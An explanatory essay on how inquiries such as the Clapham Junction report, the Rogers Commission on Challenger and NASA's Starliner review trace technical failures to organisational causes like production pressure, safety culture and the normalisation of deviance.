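# How commissions of inquiry attribute technology failures to organisations, and what becomes of their reforms

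## What a commission of inquiry is, and what it means to call an organisation a cause

A commission of inquiry is a temporary body that a government, legislature or company appoints after a serious failure to establish what happened, why, and what should change. Some are called boards, panels or public inquiries, and in a few industries a permanent agency does the same work. Usually a machine has failed, such as a spacecraft, an aircraft or a refinery. Since the 1980s, many commissions have concluded that the organisation that built or operated the machine also failed. They typically find that pressure to meet schedules or budgets reduced safety, that managers heard warnings and did not act, or that staff had grown used to working outside the rules. Commissions have reached such findings about the US space agency NASA, oil companies and the aircraft maker Boeing. The question of whether the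 organisation failed now also arises for companies that develop artificial intelligence.

Inquiries have become much more common, at least in Britain. *What we do and do not know about public inquiries* (Goodwin, Clarry and colleagues, 2025), a review of 57 works, puts the rate at about four a decade from 1900 until the 1980s and four a year between 1997 and 2001. In September 2025, 24 were under way or about to start. Their official purpose is to find facts and prevent a repetition, but the review also lists giving victims a hearing, reassuring the public, holding people to account, and letting a government look decisive.

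### Who appoints the inquiry, and what it can compel

Five kinds of body do most of this work.

| Body | Who appoints it | What it can compel | How far it may assign blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential commission (US) | The president, usually by executive order | Nothing, unless Congress grants it subpoena power | May criticise people and agencies by name; cannot decide liability |
| Statutory public inquiry (UK) | A government minister | Testimony, documents and objects | May find facts that point to fault; cannot rule on liability |
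| Standing investigator, such as the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) or Chemical Safety Board (CSB) | Congress created the agency; the president nominates its members and the Senate confirms them | Testimony and documents, by subpoena | States causes; cannot decide liability |
| Legislative committee | The legislature, with members from the political parties | In the US Congress, testimony and documents, by subpoena | May blame whom it likes and refer suspected crimes to prosecutors |
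| Panel of the agency or company under investigation | The organisation itself | Only what the organisation orders its own people to provide | Depends on the terms the organisation sets |

In Britain, the *Inquiries Act 2005* gives the minister who appoints an inquiry a good deal of control over its scope. The minister decides whether to hold an inquiry, picks the chair, and writes the terms of reference, which set what the panel may examine and whether it may make recommendations. The minister can also amend those terms, suspend the inquiry while a court case runs, and end it early after consulting the chair and giving Parliament reasons. Within those limits, the chair runs the proceedings, may take evidence on oath, and may demand witnesses and documents under section 21 of the Act.

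Chairs seldom need their power to compel evidence, because people comply with the vast majority of informal requests, according to the government's explanatory notes to the *Inquiries Act 2005*. But in 2023 the Cabinet Office challenged a notice under section 21 of the Act that required the unredacted messages of ministers and advisers. The High Court sided with the inquiry in *Rex (Cabinet Office) v Chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2023). British governments also set up non-statutory inquiries, which cannot compel evidence and depend on witnesses' goodwill.

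An organisation that investigates itself can often get at its own records quickly. However, in *The investigation of organisational factors*, Simon French, then Britain's chief inspector of rail accidents, and the human factors specialist Tabitha Steel list among the obstacles to investigating organisations that the work "may examine the actions of those who commissioned the investigation". An in-house panel can report a cracked seal without embarrassing anyone important, but if it faults the budget, it is criticising the people who will receive its report.

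### Why a safety investigation is kept apart from a court case

None of these bodies can convict anyone or award damages. Section 2 of Britain's *Inquiries Act 2005* bars a panel from determining civil or criminal liability, though the panel can still report facts from which readers might infer it. The government explains in its notes to the Act that "inquiries are not courts" and that they aim to restore confidence and prevent a recurrence, not to punish. There is also a practical reason for the limit, since investigators need to know quickly whether the same fault exists elsewhere, and an engineer who expects her words to turn up in a lawsuit will be careful what she tells them.

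American law separates the work of the NTSB, which investigates transport accidents, more strictly from litigation. A federal statute, published by the government's govinfo service, bars the use of any part of a Board report as evidence in a civil suit for damages over the accident. Courts enforce this. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a helicopter case in which a court in Washington state struck out a Board report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it. The bar applies to the Board's own report, which contains its conclusion about cause, but the Board's rules, as quoted by the law practice Alan Armstrong Law, let litigants use the factual reports of its investigators.

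An investigation's conclusion would also be unfair evidence against one side if only the other side had the chance to shape it. *The impact of NTSB reports in civil litigation*, a lawyer's article published by the American pilots' association AOPA, explains that aircraft and engine manufacturers routinely take part in NTSB investigations and comment on the final report, while pilots and their families rarely can.

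Goodwin and colleagues point out that in practice inquiries end up establishing blame whatever their formal purpose, because they borrow much of their procedure from the courts and may name people who contributed to the event. The British investigation of the 1988 rail crash at Clapham Junction in London, held under an older railway law and chaired by the barrister Anthony Hidden, did so openly. *Investigation into the Clapham Junction Railway Accident* (Hidden, 1989) gave a chapter to where responsibility lay and went through British Rail's staff by name, from the technician who did the wiring up to the regional head of signalling. Hidden had first written to everyone he might criticise so that they could find lawyers. When the report was published, The Herald said that criminal proceedings could still follow.

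### One leak, four explanations

A proximate cause is the last physical or human event that produced the failure. An organisational cause is a feature of the way people run, fund or oversee an organisation that made the proximate cause possible or left it uncorrected.

Suppose that solvent leaked overnight from a tank at a small chemical works because the seal in a drain valve had hardened and cracked. A fitter should have inspected the valve in March but did not. In January the works manager had cut the maintenance crew from six to four, and the foreman had coped by skipping valves that had never given trouble. The regulator could have questioned the cut, but its inspector had not visited in five years and had accepted the company's maintenance log without checking it.

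All four explanations can be true at once. Each suggests a different repair: a new seal, a reminder to the fitter, two more people on the crew, or a larger inspectorate. Which one the investigator calls "the cause" depends partly on where the investigator begins the story. Goodwin and colleagues cite research by Boudes and Laroche on how a chronology can look objective even though its start and end dates already suggest a plot. An investigator who begins on the night of the leak will probably name the valve as the cause. An inquiry's terms of reference can settle which explanation becomes the cause before any witness is heard.

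Professional investigators often distinguish the levels in their wording. In 2017, a train hit an engineering train at Waterloo station. Nobody had carried out a project decision to secure a set of points (the movable rails that route trains) in the correct position. *Collision at London Waterloo* (2018), by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), lists as an "underlying factor" that Network Rail and some contractors had not managed the competence of their signalling staff well enough. According to French and Steel, organisational factors of this sort include formal management systems, audits, written and unwritten working practices, awareness of risk, and how an organisation learns from experience.

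### What an inquiry has to show

To trace a failure from a faulty valve back to an organisational condition such as the budget, an inquiry must show that the condition existed, that it influenced the decision in question, and that a different condition would probably have changed the outcome.

Showing that an organisational condition existed is usually easy. In the invented case, the payroll lists six fitters in December and four in February. The inquiry must also establish whether the cut affected the decision. A note from the foreman in February saying he was skipping some valves because he was two people short would document the link. But if the fitter had a free afternoon in March and forgot the inspection, the cut had nothing to do with the leak. The inquiry then has to consider the counterfactual, which is whether a crew of six would have inspected the valve and whether the inspection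 would have found the faulty seal.

An explanation that traces a failure further back can sound deeper but be less certain, because each added link is itself uncertain. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a full crew would have inspected the valve with probability 0.8, and that an inspection would have caught the bad seal with probability 0.7. Keeping the full crew would then have prevented the leak with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If a stricter regulator would have blocked the staff cut with probability 0.5, the probability of preventing the leak by that route is 0.5 × 0.56 = 0.28. A stricter regulator might also have found the bad seal directly, which would raise the total, but that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence. Formal methods for drawing such chains exist, and have their critics, but they still require evidence for each link.

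That evidence is uneven within the Clapham report. On 12 December 1988 a crowded commuter train ran into the back of a stationary one, then struck a third. The collisions killed 35 people, and nearly 500 were injured. The signal behind the stationary train should have been red. During rewiring two weeks earlier, a technician named Hemingway had left an old wire connected at one end and loose at the other. The loose end touched its former terminal and fed current into the circuit, so the signal did not respond to the train ahead.

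The case about testing is strong. A British Rail instruction required an independent wire count, in which someone other than the installer counts the wires. After similar faults at Oxted in November 1985, managers had ordered a new testing instruction, but they took 18 months to produce it and then failed to ensure that staff followed it. The team they set up to train testers trained none. On the day of the rewiring, the testing engineer had the time and help to do a wire count but did not do one. Hidden wrote without qualification that a proper test, including the count, would have prevented the accident. That is hard to dispute, because the fault was an extra wire, which a wire count detects.

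Overtime is a weaker link. Hemingway had had one day off in thirteen weeks, and the resignalling programme left no spare weekends. Hidden reasoned that the errors were so unlike Hemingway that "there has to be a further cause". He concluded that constant weekend work had dulled Hemingway's concentration, so that after an interruption Hemingway thought he had finished the job. Hemingway denied that he was tired, and the report accepts that he was not physically tired. So the finding is plausible, but it rests largely on elimination, and careful people also make mistakes in ordinary weeks.

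British Rail first proposed the resignalling scheme in 1978, and the government approved it only in 1984. Hidden said that he had sought no evidence on whether a shortage of funds had held it back, and that the mere possibility was "enough to make the point for the future". That possibility is a fair basis for advice about how to fund safety projects, but it does not establish that a shortage of funds was a cause of the crash, and Hidden did not claim that it did.

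### Where "safety culture" came from

Many inquiries go beyond a particular roster or budget and also blame the organisation's safety culture, the shared habits and beliefs that determine how it treats danger, warnings and rules in practice. An advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term in 1986, in its summary report on the Chernobyl reactor disaster, but left its meaning open. The group's *Safety Culture* (1991) defines it as "that assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that, as an overriding priority, safety issues get the attention their significance warrants.

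The group later changed its account of Chernobyl. In 1986 it emphasised what the operators did. IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1993) kept the general conclusions but, after new Soviet studies, moved the emphasis to the faulty design of the control rods and safety systems, and added failings in regulation and management across the Soviet nuclear industry. In a passage reproduced on the consultancy Aerossurance's page *Chernobyl*, the group says that designers, builders, manufacturers, ministries and regulators also lacked a safety culture. This broader use of the term is fairer to the operators but less useful as an explanation, because a fault that everybody shares does not help an investigator choose which decision to examine.

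British inquiries soon took up the idea. Desmond Fennell's report on the 1987 fire at King's Cross underground station, Hidden's on Clapham and Lord Cullen's on the 1988 explosion of the Piper Alpha oil platform all went beyond individual error to management and working habits. Hidden wrote that an older railway culture of pride in the job, learned at work from experienced colleagues, was giving way under reorganisation and competition for skilled staff. He also had a warning from January 1988, before the crash, in which British Rail's director of operations wrote to a managing director that high local safety standards were "starting to be eroded by the change in railway culture". According to The Herald, Hidden's 93 recommendations included changes to British Rail's "safety culture".

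Lists of what makes a good safety culture overlap but do not match. The IAEA lists individual awareness, knowledge and competence, commitment from the top, motivation, supervision, and clear responsibility. It divides these into a framework that management provides and the response of staff within it. The psychologist James Reason, whose version French and Steel use, asks for a culture that is informed, reporting, learning, flexible and just. In such a culture, people know the hazards, admit errors and near misses, change what they do as a result, let expertise outrank seniority when necessary, and do not punish honest mistakes. *What is safety culture?*, from the British rail industry's safety body, RSSB, quotes definitions including "the way we do things around here" and acknowledges that there is still no agreed one.

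Nobody can observe an attitude directly, and asking about it does not help much. IAEA's advisers expected every organisation to read their description and answer, "But this is what we do already". They proposed judging attitudes by tangible signs, such as training, audits and the way managers respond to questions. The organisational psychologist Edgar Schein, quoted in nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture*, advised looking for places where conduct conflicts with stated values and then asking what drives the conduct. Evidence to the Clapham inquiry shows such a conflict clearly. A joint managing director told Hidden that if there were too few people for a job, "we slow it down". But when counsel asked the supervisor of the rewiring what would have happened that Sunday without seven extra men, the supervisor replied that the job would have gone ahead with whoever was there.

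Even a conflict like that is easier to notice after a crash, and Hidden reminded himself that hindsight can distort. An inquiry risks circular reasoning if it treats the accident as proof of a bad culture and then uses the bad culture to explain the accident. It can avoid this by using evidence from before the accident, preferably with something to compare it to. British Rail had such evidence in its records of "wrong-side" failures, in which signalling equipment fails in a way that may leave trains unprotected. Inadequate testing caused five of these a year on its Southern Region in 1985, 1986 and 1987, while the head of signalling, who was watching broader totals, believed that things were improving. British Rail counted 25 failures from inadequate checking or testing between 1985 and 1988, and 15 of them were on the Southern Region. Hidden acknowledged that the region had a great deal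 of signalling equipment and that he had no evidence on whether other regions reported as strictly. He still thought the comparison should have prompted searching questions, had any manager asked for the figures.

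## Challenger and the Rogers Commission, 1986

Two and a half years before the Clapham crash, an American commission had found similarly neglected data in the flight records of NASA's Space Shuttle. The Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. President Ronald Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state. Its members included the physicist Richard Feynman and the astronaut Sally Ride. They took sworn testimony from engineers and managers, much of it in public, and collected thousands of NASA and company documents. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, published that June, gives the immediate cause as the failure of the seals in a joint of the right-hand booster rocket. Four of its nine chapters deal with why NASA was still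 flying with that joint and why it launched that morning.

### The joint

Two booster rockets gave the Shuttle most of its thrust for the first two minutes. Morton Thiokol, a company in Utah, made them in steel segments, which workers stacked at the launch site. At each joint the rim of one segment fitted into a slot in the next, and two thin rubber rings called O-rings, the second a backup, ran round the joint to keep hot gas in. When the fuel lit, rising pressure should have pushed the first ring into the gap and sealed it.

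A pressure test in 1977 showed that the metal parts of the joint bent away from each other, so the gap widened just when the rings had to close it, and the second ring could lose contact altogether. Engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters for NASA, asked for a redesign. In January 1979 one of their memoranda called Thiokol's defence of the joint "completely unacceptable". Thiokol disputed how far the joint opened, and the design stayed as it was. In December 1982 Marshall reclassified the joint as a part without a reliable backup, which meant that one failed seal could destroy the vehicle. Three months later NASA headquarters waived its rule requiring a backup, and Shuttle flights continued.

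Cold made the flaw more dangerous, because cold rubber springs back slowly. In 1985 Thiokol squeezed O-rings between metal plates and then moved the plates apart about as fast as the joint opened. At 100°F the ring kept contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes. In flight, the second ring had little chance of sealing more than a third of a second after ignition.

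### The night of 27 January

On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature would fall into the low twenties Fahrenheit overnight. At 8.45 that evening they joined a teleconference with managers at Marshall and at the launch site in Florida. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C), the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. On that flight, in January 1985, hot gas had blown past two O-rings in the same type of joint and left soot behind them.

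Marshall's managers did not accept the reasoning. George Hardy, a senior engineer there, said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the rule might keep the Shuttle from flying until April. The managers also pointed out that gas had blown past rings on a flight at 75°F. Roger Boisjoly, one of Thiokol's seal specialists, replied that the soot from the cold flight was much worse. When someone asked him to quantify his concern, he said he could not.

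Thiokol's staff then left the call to confer. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept objecting, Thompson with a sketch of the joint and Boisjoly with photographs of the soot, until they saw that their arguments were having no effect. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. After half an hour, four managers, including Lund, decided to recommend the launch. According to Boisjoly, no engineer in the room had spoken in favour of it.

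Lund explained his change of mind to the Rogers Commission. At an ordinary readiness review, Thiokol had to show that its rockets were safe. "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," he said of that evening, and his team could not prove that the motor would fail. Nobody could have proved it, since five of the seals held even on the flight that killed the crew, as Feynman pointed out to Boisjoly at the hearing. The next morning Rockwell, which built the Shuttle's orbiter, told NASA that it could not assure a safe launch with so much ice on the pad, and NASA's managers did not treat this as an objection. The Commission decided that the ice had not contributed to the accident, but it criticised NASA for again appearing to demand proof that a launch was unsafe. Because a second contractor met the same demand from different managers, it is harder to attribute Thiokol's reversal to the tempers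 of a few people on the telephone.

The officials with authority over the launch knew nothing of the argument. NASA managed the Shuttle in levels. Mulloy, a project manager at Level III, reported through his superior, Stanley Reinartz, to Arnold Aldrich, the programme manager at Level II, who reported to Jesse Moore at headquarters. A colleague at Marshall had advised Reinartz to alert Aldrich, but Reinartz testified that he chose not to. He and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich around 11.30 that night, mainly about the ships that would recover the boosters from rough seas and briefly about ice at the launch pad, but they did not mention the argument over the O-rings. Mulloy said this was because no written launch rule covered the joint's temperature and his own level had settled the matter.

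The witnesses agree on nearly all of this sequence but disagree about motive. The Commission found that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves at Marshall's urging "to accommodate a major customer". Boisjoly had felt that pressure, but Mason said the remarks from Marshall made little difference to him, and Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider. The claim that better-informed officials would have stopped the launch rests on the word of officials such as Gene Thomas, the launch director, who said he would have stopped the countdown had he known. He probably would have, but after seven deaths hardly anyone would have testified otherwise. The Commission opened its chapter by calling a launch "highly unlikely" had the decision-makers known all the facts, but ended it with the weaker finding that the launch "might not have occurred when it did".

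### Four cold flights out of four

Both sides argued about temperature that night without the most useful figures, those from flights with no recorded O-ring damage. According to the Rogers Commission, managers compared only the flights on which O-rings had shown damage or overheating. Seven flights had shown such problems in joints of the kind that failed, at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. From those seven alone, damage seems to occur at any temperature. The seventeen flights without recorded damage had all launched at 66°F or above.

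| Joint temperature at launch | Flights | Damage or overheating | None recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 | 17 |

If damage had nothing to do with temperature, the seven damaged flights would fall at random among the 24. The first cold flight would have a 7/24 chance of being one of the seven, the second would have a 6/23 chance if the first was, and so on. The chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven is therefore 7/24 × 6/23 × 5/22 × 4/21 = 35/10,626, or about 0.3%.

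That figure includes a warm flight from 1982 whose boosters sank before anyone could inspect them. Leaving it out raises the chance to 35/8,855, about 0.4%. The cold flight at 63°F showed only heating of a ring, without erosion or soot. If it does not count as damaged, a pattern at least as strong would arise by chance about 4% of the time. People who had already seen the data also chose the dividing line between cold and warm, which makes the result look stronger than it is.

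The leak tests were a rival explanation for the damage. Before each flight, technicians pumped air into the joints to check for leaks, and from the tenth flight onwards they doubled the pressure to 200 pounds per square inch. The air blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings, which could let hot gas reach the rubber. All four cold flights came after the change. But among the fifteen flights tested at the higher pressure, all four cold ones had damage or heating, compared with two of the eleven warm ones. If temperature made no difference, all four cold flights would be among the six affected about 1.1% of the time (15/1,365). The link with cold therefore remains, though the sample is small.

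Nobody at NASA or Thiokol had done this count before the launch. No count could have shown the risk at 31°F (about −1°C), the temperature of the joint that morning, because the coldest joint on any earlier flight had been 22°F warmer. Thiokol's engineers had based their 53°F limit on the same lack of data.

Feynman found that people at NASA disagreed just as widely about the reliability of the Shuttle as a whole. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the report, he wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a vehicle near 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it near 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, he wrote, NASA could launch every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one Shuttle. He thought managers either wanted to reassure the government that funded them or sincerely believed their figure, which would show "an almost incredible lack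 of communication" with their engineers.

The Shuttle's first 24 safe flights fitted both the engineers' estimate of the risk of loss per flight, 1 in 100, and the managers' estimate, 1 in 100,000, so they could not settle the argument. The chance of 24 successes in a row is about 79% at the higher risk and almost 100% at the lower. The loss of the 25th flight strongly favoured the engineers' estimate, under which the chance of at least one loss in 25 flights is 22%, compared with about 1 in 4,000 under the managers'. By the time NASA retired the Shuttle in 2011, it had flown 135 missions and lost two orbiters.

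### Safety staff and the flight schedule

After hours of testimony, the Commission noticed that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. Nobody had thought to invite them to the teleconference. The Commission titled its chapter on them "The Silent Safety Program" and supported it largely with organisation charts and staffing figures. The chief engineer, who was responsible for safety across NASA, had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of his time on the Shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. At Marshall and at the launch site, safety offices reported to the managers whose work they checked. In 1983 NASA had stopped requiring project managers to report flight safety problems and trends to Level II. This evidence dates from before the accident and does not depend on anyone's memory. The Commission went further and said that an effective safety office could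 have prevented the accident. Such an office might well have counted the damaged flights, but its staff would still have had to persuade Mulloy.

Another chapter of the Rogers Commission's report covered the flight schedule. In 1985 NASA was planning to reach 24 flights a year by 1990. It flew nine in 1985, and the commission judged that even nine had strained the system. Some contract employees at the launch site worked 72 hours a week or more. NASA had received only 32,000 of the 50,000 spare parts it needed, so 45 of the roughly 300 parts required for Challenger's last flight came from other Shuttles. NASA held the formal readiness review for that flight while the previous mission was still in orbit. Inspectors later found O-ring erosion in the previous mission's recovered boosters, too late to be considered at the review.

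This evidence proves that there was production pressure, and the late inspection shows one way it weakened a safety check. There is less evidence that it affected the decision on 27 January, mainly Mulloy's remark about April and Boisjoly's sense that his managers were under pressure to launch. The Commission wrote only that commitments to customers "may occasionally have obscured engineering concerns". It also investigated a rumour of a planned live link with the crew during the president's State of the Union address, and found no such plan and no evidence of outside pressure to launch.

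### Poor communication or poor judgement

In October 1986 the House of Representatives' science committee, after its own investigation, praised the Commission's work but disagreed with its emphasis. The committee held that the underlying fault was poor technical judgement over several years by senior people at NASA and Thiokol who failed to fix a joint they knew had problems. It also accepted that Congress and the White House had helped create the pressure for more flights.

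The Commission's own evidence gives the committee a good deal of support. In August 1985 Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters on every case of O-ring erosion so far, and concluded that it was safe to keep flying. The Commission judged the briefing detailed enough to require a repair before the next flight. Headquarters knew about the erosion, but not about the danger from cold. Better communication on 27 January could have delayed the launch to a warmer day, but the shuttle would still have flown with the same joint.

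Neither body fully explained why competent engineers had accepted the damage for so long. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, the Commission's view was that managers "had known (or should have known)" of the hazard. That wording does not distinguish recklessness by managers who knew from a mistake by managers who should have known.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan at first expected to find that managers had broken rules to keep to a schedule. After years of work on NASA's documents and the Commission's interviews, she concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that they had largely followed the rules and that the decision to launch was a mistake. She attributed the mistake to the normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a known anomaly as normal because it has not yet caused a disaster.

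The erosion figures show this process. The designers had expected no damage to the rings. After a flight in February 1984 came back with a charred ring, Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber, and a test showed that a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed. NASA accepted that margin of about 5% and kept flying. In April 1985 a ring in a different joint, at the nozzle, lost 0.171 inches and never sealed. Engineers blamed a leak test done at too low a pressure and raised the test pressure, and flights continued. Each acceptance had an analysis and a signature behind it, and each safe return made the next acceptance easier.

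Vaughan added two conditions that kept the process going. One was a culture in which schedules and tight budgets were so familiar that people no longer saw themselves as trading safety against them. The other, which she called structural secrecy, was the way an organisation's divisions and paperwork hide information without anyone intending it. After the cold flight of January 1985, Marshall's managers saw an 18-page analysis that listed low temperature as a concern. The version that reached headquarters was a single page that did not mention temperature. On her reading, the teleconference followed the same habits, since NASA's engineers expected numbers and Boisjoly had only photographs and his judgement.

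Vaughan and the Commission read some of the same documents differently. In July 1985 Mulloy had placed a "launch constraint" on the Shuttle because of the nozzle damage, and then waived it for six flights in a row. The Commission saw a safety rule that NASA had repeatedly set aside, while Vaughan saw a waiver as a routine procedure for recording that managers had reviewed a problem. Mulloy's testimony supports her reading, since he said that a constraint required him to address the problem before each flight, not to stop flying. But NASA also required project offices to report constraints to Level II, and Marshall did not do so. This breach weakens her claim that the managers conformed to the rules.

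Another difficulty is that some people never came to see the damage as normal. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned Lund in writing of "a catastrophe of the highest order". That October Robert Ebeling, a manager at Thiokol, opened a report with "HELP!", and by December he thought the company should stop shipping motors. Charles Perrow, a sociologist of industrial accidents, similarly objected that Vaughan's emphasis on culture hid the role of power, because the people who were worried lacked the authority to stop a flight. The political scientist Todd La Porte finds the idea of culture useful but calls it a "slippery concept" in *NASA Cultures*.

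Hindsight is a problem for the theory too. Every complicated machine flies with some known anomalies, and most of them never destroy it. To show that accepting an anomaly step by step is especially dangerous, a researcher would also have to count the harmless cases, much as the Commission had to count the undamaged flights. Vaughan's account is more useful for understanding how NASA came to accept this damage than for predicting which accepted anomaly will kill someone.

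### Nine recommendations

The Rogers Commission made nine recommendations. NASA agreed with them and had already started on some. Its *Implementation of the Recommendations* dates the review of critical parts from 13 March 1986, nearly three months before the commission's report came out.

| Recommendation | What NASA or the government did |
|---|---|
| Redesign the joint, under independent review | Added a third O-ring, a metal lip to limit the opening, and heaters; a National Research Council panel oversaw the work |
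| Strengthen the programme manager, promote astronauts into management, create a safety panel | Moved control of the programme to headquarters, gave astronauts management posts, set up the panel |
| Review all critical parts and hazards | Reviewed them before flying again, with an outside audit |
| Create a headquarters safety office under the administrator | Opened one in 1986 |
| End Marshall's isolation and improve communication | Introduced regular management reviews of the whole programme |
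| Make landings safer | Improved the brakes and later added a drag parachute |
| Improve launch aborts and crew escape | Added a bail-out system that works only in gliding flight |
| Match the flight rate to resources and stop relying on one launcher | Took most commercial satellites off the Shuttle; NASA never again flew more than eight times in a year |
| Improve maintenance and the supply of spares | Bought more spares and reduced the borrowing of parts |

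Not all of these recommendations addressed the cause of the accident. The Rogers Commission said that several hazards it examined, including those in landing and crew escape, played no part in it.

The Shuttle flew again in September 1988, and the redesigned joint did not fail in any of the remaining 110 flights. The changes to the organisation did not last as well. In 1990 Congress's auditors found that the safety offices at NASA's centres still got much of their money from the programmes they checked, and urged NASA to fund them centrally. In 1996 NASA moved control of the Shuttle programme from headquarters back to the Johnson Space Center in Houston, undoing part of the second recommendation.

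## Starliner and NASA's investigation of a flight that killed no one, 2024 to 2026

After the Shuttle retired in 2011, NASA depended on Russian spacecraft to reach the International Space Station. In 2014 its Commercial Crew Program awarded fixed-price contracts to two American companies, $4.2 billion to Boeing and $2.6 billion to SpaceX, so that one could carry astronauts if the other was delayed or grounded. The companies would own the vehicles, and NASA would certify them and buy seats. SpaceX's capsule, Crew Dragon, first carried astronauts in 2020. Boeing's Starliner first carried them on 5 June 2024, when Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams left on a test flight planned for eight to fourteen days. They returned more than nine months later on a Crew Dragon.

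Starliner consists of a crew module, which lands, and a service module, which burns up on the way down. As the spacecraft approached the station on 6 June, five of its 28 thrusters failed, according to Payload, a space industry news site. Starliner could no longer move forward, and its control of pitch and yaw was poor. The crew and ground controllers got four of the thrusters working again, and the capsule docked. Helium also leaked from seven of the service module's eight manifolds. Investigators later endorsed the decision to continue with the docking, because backing away for a second attempt or returning directly to Earth could have made the thruster problems worse.

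After three months of analysis and ground tests, NASA brought Starliner back without a crew. During the descent, a thruster in the crew module also failed. That left only one thruster to control one axis of the capsule's movement, and anyone on board would have died if it had failed as well.

### Thrusters that had failed before

Starliner had already lost thrusters on both of its uncrewed test flights. NASASpaceflight (2026), a news site independent of NASA, recounts this history from a letter that the agency's administrator, Jared Isaacman, sent to staff in February 2026.

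| Flight | What went wrong | What NASA did |
|---|---|---|
| December 2019, no crew | A clock error put the capsule in the wrong orbit; ten thrusters failed | Declared a "high-visibility close call" |
| August 2021, launch attempt | 13 of 24 oxidiser valves stuck closed | Called off the launch; the capsule got a new service module |
| May 2022, no crew | Three thrusters failed | Accepted the thruster risk for the crewed flight |
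| June 2024, two crew | Five thrusters failed near the station, one more on descent; helium leaked | Declared no mishap until February 2026 |

The clock error was an obvious explanation for the ten failures in 2019, since it made the thrusters fire far more than planned, but it could not explain the three in 2022, on a flight that otherwise went largely as intended. Tests before the 2019 flight had also shown that the thrusters might get hotter than Boeing had qualified them to withstand. The Space Review's *We failed them* reports that investigators found NASA still accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving the heat problem, and misdescribed how serious it was.

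This looks like the normalisation of deviance that Diane Vaughan found in the history of Challenger's O-rings, though the Starliner anomalies were accepted with less analysis. Isaacman wrote that the earlier Starliner investigations had often stopped at the proximate cause, or accepted an anomaly without explaining it, and had sometimes got the proximate cause wrong. According to NASA, the three main problems for its joint review with Boeing after the 2019 flight were two software errors and a loss of radio contact. The thrusters were not among them. All of this was on record before Wilmore and Williams took off, so it does not depend on what anyone remembered afterwards.

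### Who investigated, and how

At first the Commercial Crew Program investigated itself. In February 2025 NASA chartered a separate Program Investigation Team to examine technical, organisational and cultural contributors. The team finished in November 2025, and NASA published the team's report, about 311 pages long, on 19 February 2026.

The team treated hardware causes separately from human ones. It listed the most probable proximate causes of each technical fault, which SpaceQ (2026), a Canadian space news site, reproduces. The thrusters that failed near the station probably did so because some of the oxidiser vaporised, a deformed Teflon valve part restricted the flow, and the guidance system placed heavy demand on them. The helium leaks probably came from seals made of a material that the oxidiser degrades. The leading theory for the crew module's thruster fault was corrosion.

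For the organisational findings, investigators interviewed 66 people, from senior managers to line engineers, about decisions, communication and relations within the teams, and quoted many of them anonymously. They also had surveys in which staff gave low ratings to team dynamics and organisational structure.

The team identified three root causes, all organisational. NASA's hands-off approach to the contract left the agency without enough knowledge of the spacecraft. Boeing's systems engineering was inadequate, so thrusters operated outside their qualified range. The Commercial Crew Program, whose culture put great weight on having two successful providers, accepted more risk as a result.

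Investigators named root causes while engineers were still looking for the technical one. They could show that the thrusters had run outside their qualified limits without knowing which part had failed, and that is enough to fault the decision to fly. It is harder to show that better engineering would have prevented the failures. Hotter tests would probably have exposed the vaporising oxidiser, but they would have been less likely to reveal corrosion in the crew module, if that is what happened there.

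The team was independent of the Commercial Crew Program but not of NASA, which chartered it and received its report. Boeing also had some say in what the public could read. Isaacman said that NASA had redacted the report "only where legally required or as directed by our commercial partner". The redactions are mostly in the technical chapters, so outsiders can check the report's technical account less easily than its account of quarrels.

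Bill Nelson was NASA's administrator during the flight, two acting administrators held the post while the team worked, and Isaacman took over in December 2025. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026), he had flown twice on Crew Dragon, the rival capsule. An incoming administrator has little to lose by publishing criticism of the previous one, and Isaacman said that the leadership failures extended up to Nelson's office. These circumstances may help explain why an in-house inquiry was so blunt, but they do not make its findings wrong.

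The team was less critical of policy that NASA still wanted. It attributed the preference for two providers to the culture of one programme, although the contracts were meant to secure two providers and the whole agency shared that goal. NASA went somewhat further in its press release, conceding that it had let the goal influence engineering and operational decisions. At the same press conference, Isaacman defended the goal.

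### Two providers and a launch that was always close

The investigators had good evidence of production pressure. NASA and Boeing scheduled more than thirty launch attempts before the crewed flight. In the five years before it, the programme spent 41 months, about two-thirds of the time, within six months of a planned launch date. The investigators found that being so often close to launch had tired people, damaged trust and restricted work to reduce risk. Engineers will hesitate to propose a test that would run past the planned launch date.

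The evidence that the wish for two providers changed particular decisions is weaker, because it comes mainly from what people thought their managers wanted. Witnesses commonly believed that the programme's management "could only succeed if Starliner launched". The decision to accept the thruster risk is consistent with that belief, but also with overconfidence in an experienced contractor, which NASA's auditors stressed.

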